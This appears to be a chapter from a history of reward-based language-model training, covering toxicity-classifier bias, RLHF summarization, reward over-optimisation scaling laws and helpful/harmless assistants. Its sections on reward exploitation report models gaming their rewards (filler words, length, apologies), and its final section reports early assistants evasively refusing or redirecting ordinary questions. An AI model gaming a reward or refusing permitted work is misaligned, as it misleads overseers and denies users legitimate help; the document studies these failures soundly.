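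A single word can also dominate the score from an openly available classifier. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, the developers of one family of such models report that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7% for toxicity, but only 0.05% without "stupid".

### False alarms on African American English

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found a similar problem with dialect. They trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets and counted how often each flagged tweets that raters had considered harmless. A separate program estimated each tweet's dialect from its words.

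| Training data | Label | False alarms, African American English | False alarms, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 100,000 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

Perspective behaved similarly on the group's examples, scoring "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, at 95%. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found bias in classifiers trained on five collections of tweets.

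Here the raters contributed to the bias. Sap and colleagues asked workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, and 42.5% of the answers were yes. When the instructions mentioned the dialect, the figure fell to 33.1%. Adding more comments labelled by the same kind of workers therefore wouldn't correct this bias, although adding comments can help when the data lacks harmless examples of a word. The table may also understate the errors, because it counts a flag as a false alarm only if the raters judged the tweet harmless.

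Perspective also misses harmful text. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which it failed to detect hatred that readers can recognize only with background knowledge, and flagged people arguing against hatred. Training a language model against such a scorer does little to discourage politely worded contempt.

### What high scores mean once toxicity is rare

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested how well Perspective's scores matched human ratings after detoxification. They used three methods to detoxify a model with 1.4 billion parameters: removing web documents with high Perspective scores before training, generating up to four continuations until a second classifier accepted one, and steering the model with PPLM. The table shows the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, as measured by Perspective.

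| Method | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| PPLM | 25% |
| Strictest filter on training data | 17% |
| Filter on output | 5% |
| All three | 1% |

The group then had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting, deliberately including many with high scores. On average, the methods that lowered Perspective's scores also lowered people's toxicity ratings. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless.

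As a method removes more of the toxic text, false alarms make up more of what the scorer still flags. Suppose that in a collection that is half toxic, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, that a text is toxic. If only one text in 50 is toxic and the scorer is otherwise equally accurate, the same score means odds of 9 to 49, or a 16% chance. If one in 500 is toxic, the chance is about 2%.

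Identity terms caused many of these false alarms. With the strictest filter on training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Cutting every continuation at 20 tokens can also cause false alarms, because the cut can fall inside a harmless word and leave "ass" at the end.

The results for Quark and for Faal and colleagues' method are in this low range. Differences between methods there may partly reflect how well each avoids words that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic.

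### What detoxification did to minority language

Welbl and colleagues also measured the next-word loss of the models trained on filtered data. With the strictest filter, the model predicted web text about as poorly as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. The loss rose more for Wikipedia sentences about actresses than for those about actors, and more for tweets in African American English than for those in white-aligned English.

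That extreme filter removed every document scoring above 0.05, or 78% of the collection. The documentation that ModsysML reproduces recommends thresholds of 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering data, because lower ones increase bias. The direction of the effect is therefore more informative than its size.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found an effect in the same direction with GPT-2 and other methods. They tested DAPT (further training on clean text), PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that kept the least toxic of ten outputs. All four used Civil Comments as training data. They then measured perplexity on harmless tweets, including matched versions in African American English and white-aligned English. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets mentioning minority identities. With GeDi at its strongest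 setting in this comparison, perplexity was almost 400 times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English, compared with about three times before detoxification.

Human readers also found that the detoxified models stayed on topic less well after prompts in African American English. Three workers compared each detoxified continuation with one from plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. For example, they preferred GeDi's continuations for topicality half as often after African American English prompts as after white-aligned ones. Training on comments and testing on tweets may have caused part of the general loss of quality, but that alone doesn't explain why quality fell more for one dialect.

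### Whether this applies to reinforcement learning

Neither group tested reinforcement learning, so their figures can't be transferred to it. But Xu and colleagues argue that the harm comes from biased labels rather than from any particular technique. If they are right, a classifier reward with the same bias should cause similar harm.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty supports this. In a slide about false alarms, Jigsaw gives "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. Suppose another harmless sentence scores 0.05 and the reward is the negative of the score. At $\beta=0.25$, training changes the festival sentence's probability relative to the other by a factor of

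$$e^{-(0.82-0.05)/0.25}\approx\frac{1}{22}.$$

The penalty limits how far the model moves, but it can't tell a justified reward from a mistaken one.

The harm from reinforcement learning could still be smaller or larger than with the other methods. Filtering removes documents before training, while reinforcement learning starts with a model already trained on them. The KL penalty discourages that model from changing too much, so it may keep more of its ability to process a dialect. But the model also generates huge numbers of sentences for the scorer to rate, which gives it many chances to learn which harmless words lower the reward.

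The nearest direct evidence is the higher perplexity that Faal and colleagues found on prompts about religion, but they had tried to make their reward less biased and didn't test dialect. A better experiment would train two copies of GPT-2, one against an ordinary classifier and one against a corrected classifier, and ask speakers of the dialect to judge both.

### Checks that make different mistakes

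If a scorer misjudges a sentence during training, it will misjudge it again when evaluating the finished model. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data and 61 used it to evaluate language models, so the same errors could enter at both stages. A useful check needs a measure that makes different errors from the scorer used in training.

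Human raters come closest to measuring what matters, but they disagree. Welbl and colleagues' raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.48. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), raters had some disagreement about 85% of comments. Raters can also share the classifier's biases. If workers unfamiliar with a dialect labeled the training data, similar workers may agree with the classifier's resulting errors.

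Saleh and colleagues counted swear words. Anyone can apply the same word list years later and get the same result, but the count misses any insult that contains no swear word.

A different classifier is an independent check only if it was trained on different data. Welbl and colleagues filtered their model's output with a separate classifier so that they wouldn't be using Perspective both to select the text and to score it. But that classifier was trained on Civil Comments, which Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, had published for toxicity research, so the two probably shared some errors. The same applies to DExperts.

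*Whispering Experts* (2024) replaced Perspective with an open classifier because Perspective's users can't choose a fixed version. The researchers picked the classifier that agreed with Perspective most, at 0.66 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Most classifiers trained on different data were reasonably good but agreed with Perspective less. A classifier that agrees closely with Perspective is a good substitute for it but is poorly suited to finding its mistakes.

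### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly, partly to correct known faults, such as false alarms on the word "gay", and partly to keep up with changing slang. But users couldn't request an older version, and Jigsaw didn't announce every change.

It was also hard to know which model Perspective API was using. In February 2022, *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues) described a new multilingual model trained on 38 million labelled records. In May, *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* still described an older design with a separate small network for each language. Lu and colleagues were scoring Quark's output during those months.

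Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper gives 49%. The most toxic of the four bands shrank from 25,000 full sentences to 5,228.

Updates also changed the order of models. HELM, a public comparison of language models, was about six months old when its 37 models were rescored. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 of them, which altered 24 positions in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th to 23rd place on the same outputs. The average worst score for UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, fell from 0.332 to 0.236.

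Researchers, including Faal and colleagues, often rescored only the continuations and kept the 2020 labels for which prompts were toxic. About 10,000 of the prompts labeled toxic in 2020 no longer counted as toxic in 2023, and milder prompts tend to produce milder continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts too, the models looked more toxic, especially after toxic prompts.

They recommend publishing the generated texts with the date they were scored, and rescoring every method's texts together before comparing the methods. An ongoing comparison such as HELM should also rescore a fixed set of texts whenever it adds a model, because any change in those scores would show that the scoring tool had been updated.

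### After Perspective closes

Researchers will soon be unable to rescore everything together with Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026 because demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw won't help users move to another tool.

Perspective's closure affects some of the early experiments more than others. Lu and colleagues used Perspective scores as the reward for both PPO and Quark, so nobody will be able to repeat that training as they ran it. Even before the closure, a new run would have used a newer version of the scorer. Saleh and colleagues and Faal and colleagues trained their own classifiers, which other researchers can rebuild if they have the same comments. For any method, researchers can still compare the original outputs using human raters or an open classifier, if someone saved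 the texts.

Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. It can serve as a fixed reference for those texts, but it can't be used to score new model output. Someone could train a substitute on the archived scores, though it would imitate the version of Perspective used for the archive rather than those of 2020 or 2022, and would reproduce its biases.

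No existing replacement solves all these problems. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's comment data. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the underlying model without renaming it. Anyone can download Llama Guard's weights, but users write their own definitions of harmful text, so their results are comparable only if they publish those definitions.

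For new studies, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions and well-calibrated scores. In the longer term, they want researchers to run a shared measuring service with published training data, a clearly stated scope and several funders, so that it wouldn't depend on one company. They have also asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's model versions. If the release includes the 2022 versions, other groups could train GPT-2 against the same reward that Lu and colleagues used.

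## Larger reward models, and what happens when a reward is pushed too far

A language model trained against a toxicity classifier can learn the classifier's mistakes, and a reward model built from human choices also makes mistakes. In the 2019 experiments on summaries, labellers tended to pick copied sentences, and GPT-2 learned to copy. OpenAI returned to the task in 2020 with better labels and larger networks, before anyone applied the method to general assistants. Its researchers also began to measure how long they could train a policy against a reward model before the text got worse.

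### Repairing the summarizer

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues kept the basic procedure of Ziegler and colleagues and again applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Most of their changes addressed specific failures in the earlier work.

| Problem in 2019 | Change in 2020 |
|---|---|
| A bug or a late delivery of labels stopped the whole training run | Labellers worked through large batches between training runs |
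| Labellers worked fast and rewarded copying | OpenAI trained its labellers closely and paid them by the hour |
| Copying was the easiest way for GPT-2 to be accurate | The policy first learned from human-written summaries |
| A network shared by the policy and the reward model overfitted | Each had its own network, with up to 6.7 billion parameters |

After each batch, the researchers retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. Later batches included summaries from already trained policies, so the reward model was still trained on new kinds of summary, unlike in the "offline" runs of 2019. The published collection contains 64,832 comparisons, about as many as the 60,000 labels used for the main 2019 summarizers.

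According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them the same hourly wage regardless of how many summaries they judged, which gave them less reason to hurry. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, held individual video calls and tracked how often each contractor's judgments matched their own.

Labellers and researchers now agreed 77% of the time, but they were choosing between two summaries instead of four, so they would have agreed by chance 50% of the time rather than 25%. A rough correction subtracts the chance rate from the agreement rate, then divides the result by 100% minus the chance rate.

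| Who made the two choices | 2019 agreement | 2020 agreement | 2019 corrected | 2020 corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labeller and a researcher | 38% | 77% | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% | 0.48 | 0.46 |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% instead of 38%, which would make the corrected figure 0.28.) The labellers' judgments had moved much closer to the researchers'. The task hadn't simply become easier, because the researchers agreed with one another about as much as before.

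Starting with training on human-written summaries probably did the most to prevent copying, as it had on Reddit posts in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues also used a separate network to predict rewards for PPO, because updates to shared weights could damage the language model early in training.

### What the larger models achieved

The labellers compared each model's summaries with the ones that the Reddit posters had written themselves.

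| Model | Preferred to the poster's summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only, about 13 billion parameters | 43% |
| Human feedback, 1.3 billion | 61% |
| Human feedback, 6.7 billion | 70% |
| The same, after adjusting for length | 65% |

Training on human choices improved quality more than making the model ten times larger, but it took a lot of computing. OpenAI needed the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor to train the 6.7-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning.

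The last row shows that a length bias remained despite the better supervision. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the maximum length allowed. Adjusting for length reduces the largest model's lead over a 50–50 split by a quarter.

The posters' summaries were also easy to beat, as the 2019 work had shown. On a stricter measure, a rating from 1 to 7, labellers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the largest model's summaries and 23% of the human-written ones. The same labellers had supplied the training comparisons, so some of the lead may reflect habits the model picked up from them.

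The models also summarized news articles well without training on news summaries. At equal length, labellers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries above the human-written ones. This result is less impressive because the labellers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its human-written summary, much as earlier labellers had in 2019.

Doubling a reward model's parameters raised its accuracy at predicting people's choices in new comparisons by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of training comparisons raised it by about 1.1.

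None of this made the summaries less harmful. Some of the Reddit posts were offensive, and OpenAI warned that learning to summarize them could lead its models to write offensive summaries. The company also thought researchers' opinions were a poor standard for goals people disagree about, and suggested hiring labellers from the groups a model would affect.

### When the score rises and the summaries get worse

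Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could train a policy against an early version of their reward model before its summaries got worse. They trained several policies with KL penalties of different strengths and had labellers judge the results. As the penalty weakened, labellers at first liked the summaries more, then less, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. With the weakest penalties, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

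In one example of heavy over-optimisation, a policy summarised a Reddit post asking whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". It mentions the age, the hobby and the hesitation, as a good summary should, but no person would write it that way.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how true quality can rise and then fall as the penalty weakens. Suppose the original model writes three kinds of summary. Ordinary summaries make up 70% and have a true quality of 0. Good ones make up almost all the rest and have a true quality of 1. One in 10,000 is a strange text with a true quality of −2, which the reward model wrongly scores at 3. It scores the other two kinds correctly. The formula multiplies each summary's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the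 reward model's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

| | Share of strange text | Predicted reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.01% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 1.4% | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| $\beta=0.25$ | 49% | 1.96 | −0.49 |

With a strong penalty, the error hardly matters because the strange text is so rare. As the penalty weakens, training increasingly favours whatever text scores highest, which is eventually the strange text. Checking the reward model beforehand would probably not reveal the problem, because labellers who judged 20,000 summaries from the original model would see about two strange ones.

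### A simulated judge

Stiennon and colleagues could test only a few policies, because every point on their curve needed many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

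The policies were GPT-3 models, most of them with 1.2 billion parameters, that had learned from human examples to follow written instructions. The researchers optimized them either with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, or with best-of-*n* sampling. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, without changing the model's weights.

Best-of-*n* has a KL divergence that anyone can calculate exactly. Rank the original model's responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by their proxy score. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank $u$, while the best of $n$ draws lands there with density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

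$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This gives 0.6 nats for the best of 4 samples, 3.2 for the best of 64 and 10 for the best of 60,000, so even picking the best of a very large number of samples stays fairly close to the original model.

### The fitted curves

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score $R$, measured from the original model's average, followed two simple formulas:

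$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ (α and β in the paper) depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes how much the policy gains at first, and $b$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain.

Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at $d=a/2b$, with a score of $a^2/4b$. (A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the highest score, but it is the distance at which that score occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $a-b\log d-b$, so the peak is at

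$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*)=b\,d^*.$$

If $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak is at $d=e$, or about 2.72, which is a divergence of about 7.4 nats. These values of $a$ and $b$ are invented, since the paper shows the fitted ones only in graphs.

| KL from original | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| **7.4** | **2.72** | **1.36** |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
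| 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

The curve is flat near the top, so stopping somewhat early or late loses little of the gain. But by 55 nats the policy has lost everything it gained, and after that it is worse than the original model. The proxy's score would have kept rising, roughly in proportion to $d$.

With reinforcement learning, a larger proxy reward model left $a$ almost unchanged and lowered $b$. In the example, reducing $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. A modest improvement in the reward model therefore allows much more training before the peak.

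Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing samples of up to 1,000 responses, or about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to the original model, where its slope would be infinite. The researchers found no formula that fitted the proxy scores well.

### Data, policy size and the KL penalty

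A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing, whatever its size. For this task, adding new comparisons helped far more than extra training on the old ones. Guessing gives an average loss of 0.693 on unseen comparisons. Going over the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

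When Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, the larger one did not exploit the proxy's mistakes noticeably more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Both policies' gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting points, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy gained less because it started with a higher score.

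At a given distance from the original model, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that other training settings could change this result.

Distance is also a poor way to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning had to move much further than best-of-*n* for the same gain, and it also moved much further before true quality began to fall. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law*, published in April 2022, reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. But in WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web to answer questions, choosing the best of 64 answers beat reinforcement learning.

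### Two kinds of error

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues discuss four ways this could happen to a reward model and use two of them to explain their curves.

The milder one is noise. Let the proxy score be the true quality $X$ plus an unrelated error $Z$, both normally distributed. Choosing texts with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors, and the expected gain in quality is the gain in proxy score times

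$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the two variances are equal, a 2-point gain in the proxy means a 1-point gain in quality. This kind of noise makes the proxy overstate the gain, but it can't make quality fall.

Quality falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves. For instance, longer answers may usually be better in the training comparisons, and the proxy may learn that longer is always better. A policy that keeps lengthening its answers far beyond those in the comparisons will eventually make them too long. Gao and colleagues had seen such answers in other experiments. They think errors of this second kind are mostly responsible for $b$.

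That explanation supports collecting labels in rounds, as Stiennon and colleagues had done, because a new reward model can learn from the text that fooled the old one. If a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the formula gives a total of

$$k\,R_{\text{RL}}(d/k)=d\,(a-b\log d+b\log k).$$

With the example's constants, going from 0 to $d=4$ in one run gives a score of 1.23, and doing it in four rounds gives 4.00. The real gain would surely be smaller. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it uses the part of the curve near the original model, where the formula is least reliable.

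### What a simulated judge can't show

The gold model stands in for people, but its labels have none of the inconsistency that Stiennon and colleagues measured among researchers. It also can't show what happens when the labels themselves are wrong. If people choose copied summaries because copying is easy to check, a proxy that predicts their choices perfectly will still teach a model to copy, and comparing the two scores won't reveal the problem. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

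One of their examples shows how far the gold model's scores can be from a person's judgment. The riddle was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" In one set of samples, the best of 10 was "A sponge", the usual answer, which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado. The proxy scored it much higher than the sponge, but the gold model gave it −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the sponge.

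The proxies and the gold model also had the same architecture and similar pretraining, so they may have shared errors. If both overrate a kind of text, the gold score stays high even though people would object to the text, so the experiment could understate the harm from over-optimisation. It also provides little evidence about policies that deliberately manipulate their reward model, because Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to do that.

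### Texts too long for one rater

For some tasks, even careful labellers can't give a useful verdict in a reasonable time. To judge a summary of a novel, for example, labellers must first read the novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) estimated that each label collected this way would cost more than 50 times as much as one collected with their alternative.

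"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" used a GPT-3 model to summarize each section of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Each step shortened the text by a factor of five to ten, so three steps would reduce a book of 100,000 words to between 100 and 800. Labellers compared two summaries of the same section, or of the same group of summaries, without needing to read the rest of the book. They were told to judge quality for the given length, which addressed the bias towards long summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had found.

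For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, received 6 out of 7 for just over 5% of its summaries, but on average it remained far below the human writers. Its summaries often read like lists of events. Dividing the task also hid context from the model. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, but the model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal.

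In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had tested human feedback against supervised training on summaries from Reddit, many of them poor. Wu and colleagues instead had the same trained labellers supply both the summaries to imitate and the comparisons. A model trained on 5,000 of each did about as well as one that imitated 10,000 summaries, and a model trained on 10,000 of each did clearly better than one that imitated 20,000. Comparisons also took a third as long to collect as summaries. Reinforcement learning therefore had an advantage, but only once the model could already write a decent summary.

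### Reward exploitation in 2026

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same problem in DPO and two similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. On the Reddit summaries, quality as judged by GPT-4 again rose and then fell with distance from the original model. Under loose limits on that distance, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, deteriorated soonest. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao's group had used for best-of-*n*, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

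Companies have since shifted much of their reinforcement learning to rewards that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, and these remain reliable through much longer training. Reward models are still useful where no such check exists. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks of this kind, counselling and fiction. In both, the reward kept rising while the score on an outside benchmark fell from its peak, which was 3.69 for counselling and 58.9 for fiction, to 3.37 and 54.8 respectively. Eventually, about 60% of the counselling replies started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The 2019 chatbot similarly earned its reward by repeatedly asking the same question.

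Their remedy has a second language model read samples during training and write a penalty for each new trick it finds. The final benchmark scores rose to 3.80 and 60.5, although the reward model's own scores were lower. Both results were slightly below the best those runs had reached earlier. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the tricks they had discovered, but the policy still found ways to exploit it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated rounds of human feedback similarly slow over-optimisation but help less each time.

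The exploited features are often as simple as they were in 2020. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions wrote answers 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points.

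An imperfect reward doesn't always lower quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every text. It ranks all texts correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour texts that training can easily make more common, as they still did in the paper's experiments.

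## From single traits to harmless assistants, 2021–2022

Until 2021, most rewards scored a single trait, such as how rude a text was or how well it summarized a post. But a general assistant has to respond to whatever people ask, and harmful answers can be polite. Courteous, accurate instructions for building a bomb would be rated non-toxic. So in 2021 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, worked towards a broader aim, usually called harmlessness. They also had to keep their models useful, and the two aims turned out to conflict.

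### Helpful, honest and harmless

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an aligned AI system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless.

| Aim | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Helpful | Attempt the task concisely, ask for missing details, and suggest a better approach if the request is ill-informed |
| Honest | Give accurate information, express the right amount of uncertainty, and not claim abilities it lacks |
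| Harmless | Avoid offensive or discriminatory text, even by implication, refuse to help with dangerous acts, and take care with sensitive advice |

Toxicity is only part of harmlessness, the aim in the last row. The Anthropic group acknowledged that all three aims are partly subjective, that ideas of harm differ between cultures, and that helping a user can harm someone else.

The group first tried to get this behaviour without reinforcement learning. It placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. The assistant in them was always polite and accurate, but no example showed it refusing a harmful request. The group tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on openings from RealToxicityPrompts. Without the conversations, larger models wrote more toxic text than smaller ones, according to an open classifier. Adding them reduced toxicity,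 and after toxic openings the reduction was greatest for the largest models.

A prompt this long takes up space and computing time in every exchange. The group therefore trained a copy of the model to behave, without the prompt, as the original did with it. If $C$ is the prompt, $p_0$ the original model and $p_\theta$ the copy, training minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(x\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big).$$

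This is called context distillation, and it differs from fine-tuning on the prompt. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning a model on that list teaches it only that such lists are common, so it doesn't start a new text at 64. Context distillation lowered toxicity about as much as the prompt did.

Askell and colleagues also compared two ways to learn from people's judgments. A model can imitate good texts or learn to score texts, as a reward model does (Anthropic calls it a preference model). When quality varied by degree, as with summaries, preference models did much better than imitation, and their lead tended to grow with model size. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program passes its tests, the two did about equally well. Large preference models also needed fewer human comparisons if they were first trained on public judgments, such as votes on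 Stack Exchange and Reddit.

Contractors' ratings rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues thought the largest model was more capable, and suspected that the contractors, who had an incentive to finish quickly, couldn't see the difference.

### Separate comparisons for help and harm

Four months later, Anthropic published a full training loop for such an assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with models, nearly always ones with 52 billion parameters. At each turn, the worker chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one.

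The workers did one of two tasks. In the helpfulness task, they asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* reply. Training then treated the less harmful reply as the better one.

| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
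|---|---|---|
| The model after context distillation | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models trained with reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

The models in the last row changed about once a week, as new comparisons came in. To test whether these updates helped, the group trained two helpfulness models on equal amounts of data, one using only comparisons from the first row and the other using an even mixture of all three. Workers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

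The group let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It selected them for the quality of their writing and conversation, not for how often they agreed with the researchers. At one stage, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. Workers and researchers agreed on only about 63% of choices between two replies, compared with 77% in the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues. After subtracting chance agreement as before, the scores are 0.26 and 0.54, respectively. People may find it harder to agree on whether a reply is harmful than on whether a summary is good, but much of the reward still came from a few people's intuitions.

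### How the two aims conflict

A preference model trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did far worse than chance on the other kind. Random guessing would be right half the time, so these models tended to prefer the worse response. For example, if a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, a model trained only on helpfulness scores a detailed plan above a refusal. A model trained only on harmlessness may score a refusal above a recipe, even when the user has asked for a recipe.

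Training on helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together largely solved this for big preference models. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for the one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, so they can apply a different standard to each.

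The group then trained policies with PPO. An assistant trained only for helpfulness was much easier to provoke than one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Constitutional AI* (2022), which builds on the same data, confirms that the assistant trained for both was significantly more harmless. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic compared models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Those trained with human feedback became harder to provoke as they grew. Plain models, models with a prompt, and models that chose the best of several samples showed no such trend. This is some of the best evidence from the period that reinforcement learning improved safety in a way that a good prompt didn't.

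The KL penalty had almost no effect. Bai and colleagues set its strength to 0.001, so a policy 100 nats from its starting point lost only 0.1 points of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 0.1-point lead raises the chance of being preferred from 50% to 52.5%. The group thought the penalty might have been unnecessary, though PPO still limited each update.

### Why early versions were evasive

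Many of the group's earlier policies gave the same exaggerated answer to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy if a user expressed the slightest displeasure.

Bai and colleagues attribute this to harmlessness being easier to achieve than helpfulness. A model can get a very good harmlessness score on almost any red-teaming prompt by replying "I can't answer that", so it only needs to recognize such prompts. Being helpful takes knowledge and skill, and there is nearly always room to improve. During training, the harmlessness scores reached the top of the range found in the human comparisons while the helpfulness scores were still in the middle, so the policy was over-optimized for harmlessness but undertrained for helpfulness.

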